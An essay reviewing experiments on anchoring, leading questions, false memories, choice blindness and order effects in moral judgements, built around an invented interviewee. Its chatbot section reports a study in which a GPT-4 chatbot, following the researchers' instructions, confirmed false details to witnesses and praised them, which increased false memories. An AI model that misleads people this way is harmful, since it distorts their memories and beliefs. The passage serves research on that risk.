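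*Coherent arbitrariness* means that the first price people state depends heavily on an irrelevant number, but their later prices respond sensibly to differences in quality and quantity. In Yoon and colleagues' version of the experiment, participants converted a random number into a price, then priced a voucher for a normal dinner and one for a fancy dinner. Those with the lowest numbers offered an average of $20.06 for the normal dinner and $27.62 for the fancy one, while those with the highest offered an average of $35.52 and $51.35. Both groups valued the fancy dinner more, but the high-number group offered more for the normal dinner than the low-number group did for the fancy one.

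An arbitrary starting figure can change a person's answers without making them inconsistent with one another. In an invented example, Ruth hears about a city that keeps phone records for two years, then says her own city should keep phone records for 90 days and bus-card records for 30. If she had heard about a city that keeps phone records for a week, she might have said 15 days and 5. In both cases, she would keep phone records three times as long as bus-card records. A questioner comparing her answers within either interview would find nothing wrong, and asking about ten more kinds of record might only produce ten more answers scaled to the same starting figure.

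MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* makes the stronger claim that preferences become "imprinted" after a first decision and then stay largely fixed. Another experiment by Yoon and colleagues suggests a limit to this. Participants drew a new number for each of six products, and each extra dollar in the number raised the price they stated by about 26 cents. If the first decision had largely fixed their preferences, the later numbers would have had little effect. Perhaps imprinting applies only to closely related goods, such as longer and shorter bursts of the same noise.

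### The dispute over size

Economists took a strong interest in these results because their theories usually assume that people's choices reveal stable preferences. Two later experiments cast doubt on the size of the effect. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated one of the noise experiments in Bologna. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations when the anchor is transparently uninformative*, asked students in Amsterdam to price a bottle of wine. The table compares the average price after a low figure with the average after a high one.

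| Experiment | People | Low figure | Average price | High figure | Average price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, six products | 55 | $0–49 | $14.24 | $50–99 | $25.02 | 76% |
| Original, noise | 132 | $0.10 | $0.40 | $0.50 | $0.60 | 50% |
| Original, noise | 90 | $0–4.90 | $3.55 | $5–9.90 | $5.76 | 62% |
| Original, noise | 53 | $0.10 | $0.43 | $1.00 | $1.30 | 202% |
| Original, noise | 44 | $0.10 | $0.34 | $0.90 | $0.73 | 117% |
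| Bologna, noise | 116 | €0.10 | €0.20 | €0.50 | €0.25 | 29% |
| Amsterdam, wine | 316 | lower half of €0–9.90 | €5.79 | upper half of €0–9.90 | €6.07 | 5% |

The Bologna students listened to the noise for 30 seconds. One group then said whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and another whether they would for 50 cents. A third group skipped this question. Everyone then stated, in nine rounds, the smallest payment they would accept for 10, 30 or 60 seconds of the noise. The group without an anchor asked for 22.8 cents on average, between the other two groups. The difference between the anchored groups was small enough to be chance (p = 0.25). It also depended on a rule from the original study that counted every answer above 100 cents as 101. Without the rule, the low-anchor group asked for 27.9 cents and the high-anchor group for 27.8.

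Before the article was in print, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that Maniadis and colleagues had misread their own data. They argued that the experiment was too imprecise to distinguish no effect from a large one. Almost half of the students' prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for them to fall. People also tend to round, so someone whose price doubled from 3 cents to 6 because of an anchor might say 5 cents either way. The length of the noise also had a smaller effect in Bologna than in the original experiment, and relative to that effect, the anchor's effect was about as large as in the original.

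The choice of units explains much of the disagreement. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in Bologna runs from about −4 to +15 cents, which excludes the original 20 cents. But the Bologna students asked for much less money overall, so the interval includes the original effect when both are measured as percentages. Its upper limit of 15 cents is 78% of what the low-anchor group asked for, compared with 50% in the original. Measured in standard deviations, the effect was 0.26 in Bologna and about 0.94 in the original, and the Bologna interval excludes the original estimate. Maniadis and colleagues warned against drawing conclusions from this one small experiment. They pointed out that the original data were lost and that one of the reported tests implied more participants than the two anchored groups should have had. The Bologna result is therefore weak evidence that the original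 estimate was too high, and almost no evidence that the effect is zero.

Simonsohn and colleagues also examined whether selective reporting could have produced the original results. When an effect doesn't exist and researchers publish only the statistically significant results, p-values just under 0.05 are as common as very small ones. Four of the five original experiments had p-values below 0.01, and the fifth was below 0.02, so selective reporting is an unlikely explanation.

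Yoon and colleagues repeated the experiment with products to address the dispute. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis had found no effect in 2012 with 78 students, who generated their random numbers on a computer and knew they were in an experiment, whereas Ariely and colleagues had used social security numbers in a class. Yoon and colleagues varied these features among 116 students, some of whom used social security digits while others drew from a deck of 100 numbered cards. On average, each extra dollar in the anchor raised the stated price by 19 cents, and neither the source of the number nor the way the students were recruited made a detectable difference. In a second experiment with 82 students, the increase was 23 cents, whether or not the students thought of the task as a class exercise. Asking participants to recall what they had paid for similar products did not prevent the effect either.

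The effect was larger when the anchors covered more of the range of prices that people found realistic. Both $25 and $75 are far more than most participants would pay for a box of chocolates, so which one they see hardly matters. For a keyboard, the two prices are near opposite ends of what people would pay. Fudenberg and colleagues' anchors covered the realistic range less well than those in the other studies, which may explain a small part of their null result.

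That explanation doesn't work for the Amsterdam experiment, where the anchors ran from €0 to €9.90 and the bottles cost €6 or €7.50. Each student rolled a ten-sided die twice in front of the experimenter to produce a price, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it, and then named the lowest price they would accept. Each extra euro in the anchor raised that lowest price by about 2 cents (confidence interval −10 to +14 cents). The whole interval is below the 19 to 26 cents that Yoon and colleagues found.

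Ioannidis and colleagues think the die explains the difference, because it made clear that the number had nothing to do with the wine. They support this with a small meta-analysis of experiments that used real payments. Anchors had a clear effect when participants could have taken the number as informative, and none when they could not. In an earlier study by Chapman and Johnson, 34% of participants in one experiment and 15% in another said they had considered their social security number informative. The explanation also fits the later part of the Amsterdam experiment, where after the students traded wine with each other, their prices moved closer to those of their partners, whose offers were a better guide to what the wine was worth.

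The evidence that obviously random numbers cause no anchoring at all comes from only two papers, the Amsterdam one and the 2012 paper by Fudenberg and colleagues. The account also holds only if Yoon and colleagues' participants saw some meaning in a card from a shuffled deck. Ioannidis and colleagues argue that this is possible because the instructions didn't rule out a link between the card and the true price, but nobody asked the participants what they believed. Ariely and colleagues maintain that a rational response to information can't explain their results, and it would hardly be rational for people to treat their own social security digits as a guide to the price of chocolates.

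### Prices compared with facts

*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2021) combined 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept. The pooled correlation between the anchor and the stated price was 0.27 (confidence interval 0.19 to 0.34), so the anchor accounts for about 7% of the variation in prices. Even that share can be a lot of money, because most of the variation comes from real differences in taste. Yoon and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.27 in a smaller set of closely matched experiments.

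The average hides large differences. About 88% of the variation between the 53 results reflects real differences between studies, not chance. The type of anchor mattered most clearly:

| Type of anchor | Studies | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly random | 23 | 0.21 |
| Fixed, with no explanation | 20 | 0.28 |
| Relevant to the item, such as a price someone else paid | 10 | 0.42 |

The correlation of 0.21 for random anchors may not contradict the Amsterdam result, because Li and colleagues' random category includes social security digits, which Ioannidis and colleagues regard as open to misreading. Later studies found smaller effects than early ones. A plot of the results suggests that some small studies with weak effects may never have been published, although a formal test did not confirm this. The true average may therefore be somewhat lower than 0.27.

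*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* (Schley and Weingarten, 2026) is the largest summary of anchoring across all kinds of judgement, covering 2,601 results. In its comparisons of high with low anchors, answers differed by an average of 0.83 standard deviations, and the effect was still large after corrections for publication bias. Li and colleagues' correlation for prices converts to about 0.55 on the same scale. This suggests that anchors move prices less than they move numerical judgements in general, though the comparison is rough because the larger collection mixes many kinds of judgement and the studies differ in design.

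Results for factual questions are also more dependable. Klein and colleagues' 36 samples, which gave such uneven results on the question about foreign reporters, also included classic anchoring questions about facts, and the effects on those were even stronger than in the original studies. No similar project has settled how dependable anchoring is for prices. Anchors have a well-established, moderate effect on stated prices on average, but the size of the effect in a new setting is hard to predict, and it may vanish when people can see that the number is meaningless.

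Someone designing an interview about values can't rely much on that exception, because questioners seldom choose figures at random. A figure in an ordinary question usually looks relevant, and anchors that looked relevant had the largest effect on prices.

Paying people for accurate or truthful answers does not reliably reduce the effect of a starting figure. In Li and colleagues' data, the correlation was 0.31 in studies without financial incentives and 0.16 in those where every participant had one, but the difference disappeared after they accounted for other features of the studies. Schley and Weingarten report smaller effects with incentives, while the experiment with 1,968 participants, which compared conditions directly, found little or no difference.

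### The first bid in a survey about public goods

*Contingent valuation* puts a price on things that no market sells by asking people what they would pay for them. Many people find it hard to name a price unprompted, so the interviewer may suggest a first bid, then a higher one after a yes or a lower one after a no. The two answers place the person's value between two figures. *Starting-point bias* occurs when people anchor on the first bid.

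A simple formula, which treats the anchored value as a weighted average, shows how this can mislead an analyst. Let $w$ be what a person would pay if nobody had suggested a price, $b$ the first bid, and $\gamma$ the strength of the anchor. After hearing the first bid, the person answers as if their value were

$$w' = (1-\gamma)\,w + \gamma\,b$$

Suppose Ruth would pay $24 to protect a beach, the first bid is $50, and $\gamma$ is 0.2, close to what Yoon and colleagues found for products. She refuses $50, but the bid raises her value to $29.20, so she accepts the second bid of $25. The analyst records that the beach is worth between $25 and $50 to her. Her answers are consistent with each other, but the range excludes her original value of $24. A longer adaptive search has the same weakness, whether it starts high or low. The formula is unlikely to hold for absurd bids, because prices beyond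 what anyone would consider paying tend to have similar effects.

In 1998 Green, Jacowitz and colleagues asked people whether they would support a policy that required them to pay a certain amount to save 50,000 seabirds off the Pacific coast from small oil spills, and then asked for the most they would pay. People who had heard larger amounts stated larger ones. Li and colleagues put the correlation between the two amounts above 0.8, an extreme outlier among the studies they collected. They did not have the raw data, so the figure depends on a conversion from published results. When they repeated their analysis without this study, the pooled effect was smaller, but their conclusions about what makes anchoring stronger barely changed.

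The effect is probably stronger here than for wine or keyboards. Hardly anyone has a price for seabirds in mind, and Ioannidis and colleagues found that figures that seem informative have more influence on prices for unfamiliar things. Respondents could also reasonably assume that an amount in a proposed policy was close to what the policy would cost. Someone who agrees to pay $50 on that basis may be willing to pay a fair share, which is a real attitude but not a measure of what the birds are worth to them.

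A survey can estimate an anchor's average effect by giving randomly chosen groups different first bids. Correcting Ruth's answer would require knowing how strongly anchors affect her. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates and concluded that existing measures of a person's susceptibility cannot be relied on. Armstrong's proposal to divide out a known bias is therefore hard to apply to anchors, because the average correction may be too large or too small for any given person.

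## What does leading wording do, and does the effect last?

A question doesn't need a figure in it to pull an answer one way. Leading questions can do it in at least four ways, and the pollster could use any of them on Ruth:

- A question can presuppose a fact. "How many murders must phone records solve before you accept them?" takes for granted that the records solve murders and that some number would win Ruth over.
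- A question can name only one side. "Do you favour storing phone records?" leaves Ruth to think of the alternative herself.
- A question can invite agreement. "Do you agree that the police need phone records to catch killers?" makes yes the easy and polite answer.
- A question can restate an earlier answer with a slant. Ruth has said that the police may read one bomber's messages. "Since you put safety before privacy, would you store the records?" turns that into a principle she never stated.

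### Forbidding and not allowing

The best-known wording experiment concerns questions that name one side. Donald Rugg, who published it in 1941, asked half of an American sample whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. As Frankovic recounts in *Forbid Or Allow?*, 75% would "not allow" the speeches but only 54% would "forbid" them. (Some accounts give 62% and 46%, which include people with no opinion in the total.)

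Not allowing a speech is in practice the same as forbidding it, so the two halves should have agreed. If everyone who would forbid the speeches would also decline to allow them, about 21% of people would say no to both questions. Someone with a mild dislike of such speeches could reasonably answer this way, because "forbid" sounds harsh and "allow" can sound like approval.

On this interpretation, the wording changes people's answers but not their attitudes. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* reports supporting experiments in which people with similar attitudes translated them into different answers depending on the wording, though the two questions measured the attitude equally well. An analyst who knows this can still learn something from either version, but a city council would be misled if it read "54% would forbid" as the level of support for a ban.

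Frankovic suspected that Rugg's result might have faded. In a 1989 American survey, 34% would forbid a speech by an admitted communist, and nearly the same share, 35%, would not allow it. But in the same year, 19% of Americans said the law should forbid marriages between black and white people, while 32% said it should not allow them. The effect on Rugg's own question has lasted. In *Investigating variation in replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) report that they also put the question to their 36 samples and found a larger pooled effect than the original, though its size varied from sample to sample.

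Questions that invite agreement can produce majorities for opposite views. Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, compared agree-disagree statements with questions that offer a choice between two positions. In a 1974 experiment, they found that about 60% agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, while in another part of the sample about 57% agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. At least a sixth of the public would apparently have agreed with whichever statement the interviewer read out.

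A slanted word can also bring a value to mind. In another 1974 experiment by Schuman and Presser, 65.8% of Americans said that a person who opposes all religion should be allowed to speak in their town. When the question included the words "the freedom to speak", 71.7% said yes. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, repeated this with 23,370 people and found the effect in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in six other countries. They argue that it appears only where people value freedom highly and often hear about it. Their evidence for this comes partly from European survey data and partly from national anthems, which are a rough guide to what a population values. If they are right, the word changes answers only among people who already care about freedom, by reminding them that it is at stake. That is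 harder to call a distortion than the gap between "forbid" and "not allow", although a pollster who mentions freedom but not, say, respect for believers has still chosen which value to bring up.

### Misleading questions and memory

Survey experiments on leading wording usually end once people have answered. To find out whether a leading question has a lasting effect, researchers have to question the same people again later, as psychologists who study witnesses have done since the 1970s.

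In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents. After each film, the students described the accident and estimated how fast the cars were going. The question said the cars "hit" each other for some students, and used "smashed", "collided", "bumped" or "contacted" for others. Average estimates ranged from 31.8 miles an hour for "contacted" to 40.8 for "smashed". The cars' real speed affected the estimates less than the verb did, with an average estimate of 37.7 for a crash staged at 20 miles an hour, and 39.7 and 36.1 for two staged at 40.

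The verb might have nudged students who were hesitating between 30 and 40 mph, without altering what they remembered. Loftus and Palmer tested this in a second experiment, in which 150 students watched a film of a multiple crash. They asked 50 students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, asked another 50 the same question with "hit", and did not ask the rest about speed. A week later, they asked all the students whether they had seen any broken glass. There was none in the film, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven of the "hit" group and six of those not asked about speed. The difference was smaller but remained among students who had given similar speed estimates. Loftus and Palmer concluded that the word had merged with the memory, so that the students recalled a worse crash than the one they saw.

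The evidence for this famous result is weaker than its reputation suggests. The broken-glass finding rests on a difference of nine people, and several later teams could not reproduce the verb's effect on speed estimates. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, tested that effect again with 1,204 people and found no overall difference, even between "smashed" and "contacted". The verb did seem to matter more for people who had written only a short description of the crash beforehand, which suggests that less detailed memories are easier to influence. The study did not retest the question about broken glass.

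The broader finding that false information after an event can alter what witnesses report is much better supported. A question can supply the information by presupposing it, as in an example from 1975: "How fast was the white car going when it ran the stop sign?" *The misinformation effect* (Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, 2026) used written statements instead of questions. Participants watched a car accident made in a video game and later read what another witness had supposedly seen. Those who read about the wrong traffic sign were less likely to pick the right one in a test. Some of them may only have been deferring to the other witness, or giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. So in a second experiment, participants bet points on their answers and chose from four signs instead of two. The effect got smaller but did not disappear, so part of it is a change in what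 people are willing to report, and part seems to be a change in memory.

### The same questions from a chatbot

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it matters who or what asks misleading questions. The researchers showed 200 people a silent security-camera video of an armed robbery at a shop, then randomly divided them into four groups of 50. One group filled in an online form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", though the robbers had come on foot. A second group got the same questions from a scripted chatbot that did not comment on the answers. A third got them from a chatbot run by the language model GPT-4, which replied to each answer. The control group skipped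 this stage. Everyone then rated whether they had seen various things in the video, on a scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", and nearly all of them did so again a week later.

The table shows how many of the five false details the average participant claimed to remember, as a percentage.

| Group | Immediately | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
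| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the form, so putting the questions in a chat window had little or no effect. The generative chatbot did significantly worse than both, but Chan and colleagues had instructed it to reinforce false answers as well as ask the questions. When a participant said yes to the question about the camera and the car, the chatbot replied that the answer was correct, repeated the false detail, suggested that the camera might have caught the robbers' faces, and praised the participant's attention. When another participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match the records and that only a few people had noticed the tattoo. That participant later reported having seen the tattoo.

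This is close to restating an answer with a slant, since the chatbot turned a bare "yes" into a detailed observation and repeated it to the witness. The experiment had no group in which a person or a fixed script gave the same false confirmation, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the language model and how much any interviewer could produce by telling witnesses that the police records agree with them. The participants also believed they were talking to a police chatbot, and someone who trusts the police may agree that there was a tattoo without picturing one.

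The generative chatbot's effect lasted the week, though its lead over the control group narrowed from about 26 points to 16 because the control group's errors almost doubled. The control group's first set of memory questions had mentioned things like the tattoo, which may be one reason for the increase. Chan and colleagues also report that people were about twice as confident in their false memories after the generative chatbot as in the control group. But a false memory scored at least 1 on their confidence scale, and the control group averaged 0.475, so the averages must include people who had no false memories and scored zero. Some of the difference in confidence may therefore just be a difference in how many people had false memories.

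*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 180 people, found a similar effect. It studied chatbots that slipped false information into conversations about an article participants had read. Misleading chatbots had the largest effect on false memories, but the experiment tested only immediate recall, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*. Four of the paper's five authors also worked on the robbery experiment, so it is not an independent replication.

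### Defending an answer one never gave

Chan and colleagues could count false memories because the video shows how the robbers arrived. Sudman and Bradburn's *Response Effects in Surveys* (1974) similarly defines an error in a survey answer as its distance from the true answer, using a person's total income in 1973 as an example. There is no comparable record of how much Ruth values privacy, and a person who revises a value during an interview may not be making a mistake. So the 36% in the table is not an estimate of how many of a person's values a chatbot could change.

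The memory findings do apply to a person's memory of her own earlier answers, which matters in a long interview. If Ruth comes to believe that she put safety before privacy, she may reason from a position she never took. Swedish psychologists have created this situation deliberately. They use the term *choice blindness* for people's failure to notice that an answer presented as their own is not the one they gave.

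In a 2012 experiment by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 160 people rated how far they agreed with a page of moral statements on a clipboard. When they turned the page, a glued slip bearing some of the statements came away, exposing altered versions next to the original ratings. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government surveillance of email ought to be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it ought to be permitted. The researchers then asked participants to read out some of the statements and explain their ratings. Each form contained two reversed statements, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Many argued fluently for the opposite of the view they had given minutes earlier.

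In a study published in 2013, Hall and colleagues did something similar with voters before a Swedish general election. They secretly changed people's answers on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, so that each person's total score put them in the opposite camp. Participants noticed no more than 22% of the changes, and 92% accepted the altered score as their own. When they were asked again how they would vote, 48% were open to switching sides, though this includes people who had been undecided from the start.

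None of this proves that anyone's values changed, because people may go along with a form if they assume they misread it the first time, or if correcting a researcher is awkward. Retests give better evidence of whether attitudes changed. In 2018 Strandberg and colleagues altered some of the answers that 140 people had given on political issues. One group only had to confirm the altered answers, and another also had to give reasons for them. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues again, later in the session and a week afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the altered answers, and considerably further in the group that had given reasons. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result.

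After only a week, some participants may have remembered the false answer and repeated it. The people who accepted an alteration also probably had weaker views on that issue, and their ratings would have drifted anyway. But neither point easily explains why giving reasons made the shift larger. This is a problem for interviews about values, because "why do you think so?" is one of the most natural questions to ask, and asking it after a slanted restatement may entrench the slant more than expose it. It is unclear how far a mild slant would move people, since it is harder to notice than a full reversal but also closer to their original view.

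### Choosing and then preferring

An honest question might also have a lasting effect, if making a choice changes what a person likes. In 1956 Jack Brehm had women rate household products such as toasters, choose one of two to take home, and rate them all again. Ratings of the chosen product rose and ratings of the rejected one fell, especially when the two had first been rated similarly. Psychologists took this as evidence that people reduce the discomfort of a hard choice by persuading themselves they chose well.

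In 2010 Chen and Risen showed that the same pattern would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose that a rating is a person's real liking $v$ plus some random error, and that a researcher picks two products with equal first ratings. The person tends to choose the one she really likes more. If $c$ is the chosen product and $r$ the rejected one, the expected gap between their second ratings is

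$$E[\text{rating}_2(c) - \text{rating}_2(r)] = v_c - v_r > 0$$

Suppose a woman's real liking is 6 for a toaster and 5 for a coffee maker, but one day she rates both at 5.5. She then chooses the toaster. When she rates them again, her ratings will be 6 and 5 on average. Because the first ratings showed no gap, she seems to like the toaster more relative to the coffee maker than she did before, but her choice only showed the researcher which one she already preferred.

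One remedy is a control group that rates everything twice and chooses only afterwards. Any change between this group's two ratings can't come from the choice, so researchers can subtract it. Chen and Risen found such a change, so at least part of the classic effect was an artefact. But a real effect seems to remain. In 2021, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined 43 studies with suitable controls and found that choosing still moved preferences by about 0.4 standard deviations.

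Another design keeps existing preferences from influencing the choice. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) told people that the names of two holiday destinations would flash up too quickly to read, and asked them to pick one. The screen actually showed meaningless symbols. Afterwards people rated the destination they believed they had picked more highly than before, but not if they thought a computer had picked it for them. In a 2012 study by Sharot and colleagues, people made choices between destinations that they knew were hypothetical, and the change in their ratings was still there two and a half to three years later.

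These experiments tested choices between things like holidays and toasters, and most used options that people liked about equally, so the results may not carry over to values like privacy and safety. A choice is unlikely to change a firm view much. The effect matters most for close calls, which are also the cases a questioner has most reason to ask about, because she learns little from an answer she could easily predict. Chen and Risen showed how a choice can reveal a preference that earlier ratings missed, and the controlled experiments show that a choice can also create one, so Armstrong seems to have been right that hypotheticals do some of both.

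## Do moral dilemmas show the same effects, and does expertise help?

Judgements about killing might be firmer than preferences between toasters, and firmer still among people who study ethics for a living. Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly with two versions of a thought experiment called the *trolley problem*:

- In *Switch*, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. A bystander can flip a switch that sends it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person instead.
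- In *Push*, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man into the boxcar's path. His body will stop it, and he will die.

Most people accept flipping the switch but reject pushing the man, although both actions kill one person to save five. The *doctrine of the double effect* would justify this difference, because it holds that harming someone as a means to a good outcome is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect. In Push, saving the five requires the man's body, while in Switch, flipping the switch would save them even if nobody were on the sidetrack.

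### The same cases in two orders

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave pairs of cases like these to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. Participants rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad. The table shows how many gave both actions the same rating.

| Group | Switch first | Push first |
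|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People who saw Push first tended to condemn pushing the man and flipping the switch about equally. People who saw Switch first tended to accept flipping the switch, but many still condemned the push. The order affected the philosophers' ratings about as much as everyone else's, and this was also true of the 91 philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics.

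Order effects were also no smaller among philosophers than among non-philosophers for two other kinds of scenario pair. One compared a drunk driver who hits a tree with one who hits a girl. The other compared snatching a drowning person's life vest with failing to offer one's own.

At the end of the questionnaire, participants said whether using one person's death as a means of saving several others is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect. The doctrine of the double effect holds that it is worse. Philosophers' answers varied with the order in which they had seen the cases. Among those who saw Switch first, 54% had rated the two actions alike, and 62% later endorsed the doctrine. Among those who saw Push first, 73% had rated the actions alike, and 46% later endorsed the doctrine.

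The gap was wider when the order of a second pair of cases encouraged the same pattern of ratings as the first. All the philosophers had read the same cases by the time they answered. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"* that 70% of them endorsed the doctrine when both pairs encouraged unequal ratings, and 28% when both encouraged equal ones. Among the ethicists, the figures were 62% and 29%.

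Schwitzgebel concludes that the order of the cases influenced some philosophers' judgements, and that they then chose a principle to fit those judgements. Fitting principles to judgements about cases is a normal method in ethics, and it is fine if the judgements are sound. But if order affected the judgements, it also affected the choice of principle. For someone eliciting values, this would be worse than a shift in a single answer, because a general principle covers many cases that nobody has asked about.

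### More time, more knowledge

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, then looked for conditions that would shrink the order effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and one other case, either Push or a variant called *Drop*, in which a lever opens a trapdoor and drops a person into the boxcar's path. The researchers told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

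The order effect appeared again. Among people who saw Switch first, 24% rated Push and Switch the same, compared with 45% of those who saw Switch second. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%.

The instructions to reflect roughly doubled the time people took and changed their answers. Of the people told to reflect, 39% rated the two actions alike, compared with 54% of the others. But the instructions did not reduce the effect of question order, which is consistent with Tourangeau and Rasinski's account of memory.

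The order effect was also no smaller among philosophers who knew the subject than among other philosophers. This was true of the 77% who were familiar with trolley problems and the doctrine, the 40% who said they had held a stable opinion about them before the study, and the 20% who claimed expertise. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the actions alike rose from 26% with Switch first to 56% with Switch second, while among the remaining philosophers it rose from 42% to 52%. There were only 99 specialists, though, and the difference between the two increases could be chance. Philosophers as a whole showed a slightly smaller effect than non-philosophers, which could also be chance. The study therefore makes it unlikely that expertise removes the effect, but expertise could still reduce it modestly.

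A second set of questions used a choice that Tversky and Kahneman made famous. In one version, a disease threatens 800 people. One programme will save 200, and another has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. On the first problem of this kind, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the description counted the people who would die, but only 32% did when it counted the people who would be saved, although the numbers were equivalent. Non-philosophers answered much the same way (83% and 43%). Everyone then saw a similar problem with the opposite wording, and their choices were closer to an even split than those of people who had seen that wording first.

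The earlier finding about principles did not hold up as well. This time 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second, a small difference in the opposite direction from the earlier one. The confidence interval excludes a gap as large as the 16 points found in 2012. Two changes to the study could matter: the disease questions now came between the trolley cases and the question about the doctrine, and half the participants were told to reflect. Only 66 philosophers who did not already know about such research answered under conditions close to the original ones, too few to settle the matter. The effect of order on judgements about the cases is much better established than its effect on principles.

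The 2015 study did find that the choice of cases can influence which principles people endorse. Non-philosophers endorsed the doctrine more often after Push (60%) than after Drop (50%), although it treats the two cases alike because both involve using a death as a means. Pushing someone by hand seems worse than pulling a lever, and some people apparently explained that reaction with the doctrine, which is not about physical contact. Among philosophers, the figures were 63% and 57%, a difference that could be due to chance.

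### Why Push has more influence than Switch

Seeing another case first changes ratings of Switch more than ratings of Push or Drop. In the 2015 study, where 4 was neutral and higher ratings meant morally worse, Switch scored 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so its average rating went from fairly good to slightly bad. When the other cases came second, their ratings fell, Push from 5.5 to 5.2 and Drop from 4.8 to 4.3.

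Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) point out in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* that smaller studies had found the same imbalance. In a 2008 experiment by Lanteri and colleagues, 94% accepted flipping the switch when that case came first and 78% when it followed Push. In the Push case, 46% accepted pushing when it came first and 48% when it came second.

Wiegmann and colleagues expected a larger effect if each case closely resembled the one before it. They wrote five cases in which an employee could save three railway workers by causing one stranger's death. The series changed gradually from a version of Push to a version of Switch. Half of the 50 participants read the cases in that order and half in reverse, rating from 1 to 6 how far they agreed that the employee should act. A separate group of 100 students each rated just one case.

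| Case | Rated alone | Series starting with Switch | Series starting with Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Next to Push | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Middle case | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Next to Switch | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Switch | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

When the series started with Switch, the ratings were close to those of people who had seen only one case, and 17 of 25 participants agreed with flipping the switch. When it started with Push, ratings stayed low to the end, and only 8 of 25 agreed with flipping the switch. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting Push, only three went on to accept Switch. Of the 17 who began by accepting Switch, 11 went on to reject Push.

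This shift is larger than earlier studies had found. But the experiment was small, and no group went straight from Push to Switch, so it can't show that the gradual steps caused the larger shift.

Lanteri and colleagues proposed emotion as one explanation for the imbalance. In their account, pushing a man to his death provokes a strong reaction that reasoning barely alters, and the feeling carries over to Switch, which people would otherwise judge more coolly. Drop tests this indirectly because it removes the physical contact. People judged Drop less harshly than Push, and their opinion of it was somewhat less firm. But seeing Drop first changed the number of people who rated the two actions alike by as much as seeing Push first did. If the effect came from horror at a physical push, Drop should have had less influence, although a trapdoor may be upsetting enough to produce the same effect.

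Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people feel more need to justify a prohibition than a permission. Someone who rejects Push may think "you must not kill an innocent person" and then apply that rule to every later case, whereas someone who accepts Switch may not have thought of any rule. Their experiment tested neither this explanation nor the emotional one.

Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann later proposed that people carry over how they see the causal structure of one case to the next. In Push, the action causes the man's death, which in turn brings about the rescue. In Switch, the action separately saves the five and kills someone else. A person who sees Switch alone may attend mostly to the rescue, but after Push the path from the action to the victim stands out. Seeing Switch first has no similar effect on Push, because the path from the action to the rescue in Push includes the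 man's death. This account fits the results for Drop, which has the same causal structure as Push, but those results don't rule out the other explanations.

A wish to be consistent probably also contributes. It would explain why people's choices in the disease problems moved towards an even split whichever wording they saw first. But if it were the only cause, accepting Switch should make people more willing to accept Push, and it mostly doesn't. People seem to become consistent by changing the judgement they hold less firmly, but this doesn't explain why they hold their judgement of Push so much more firmly.

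### What the critics dispute

*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that most believe moral expertise exists and that their training contributes to it. Results like these challenge that belief, but several philosophers have questioned whether the experiments measure expertise.

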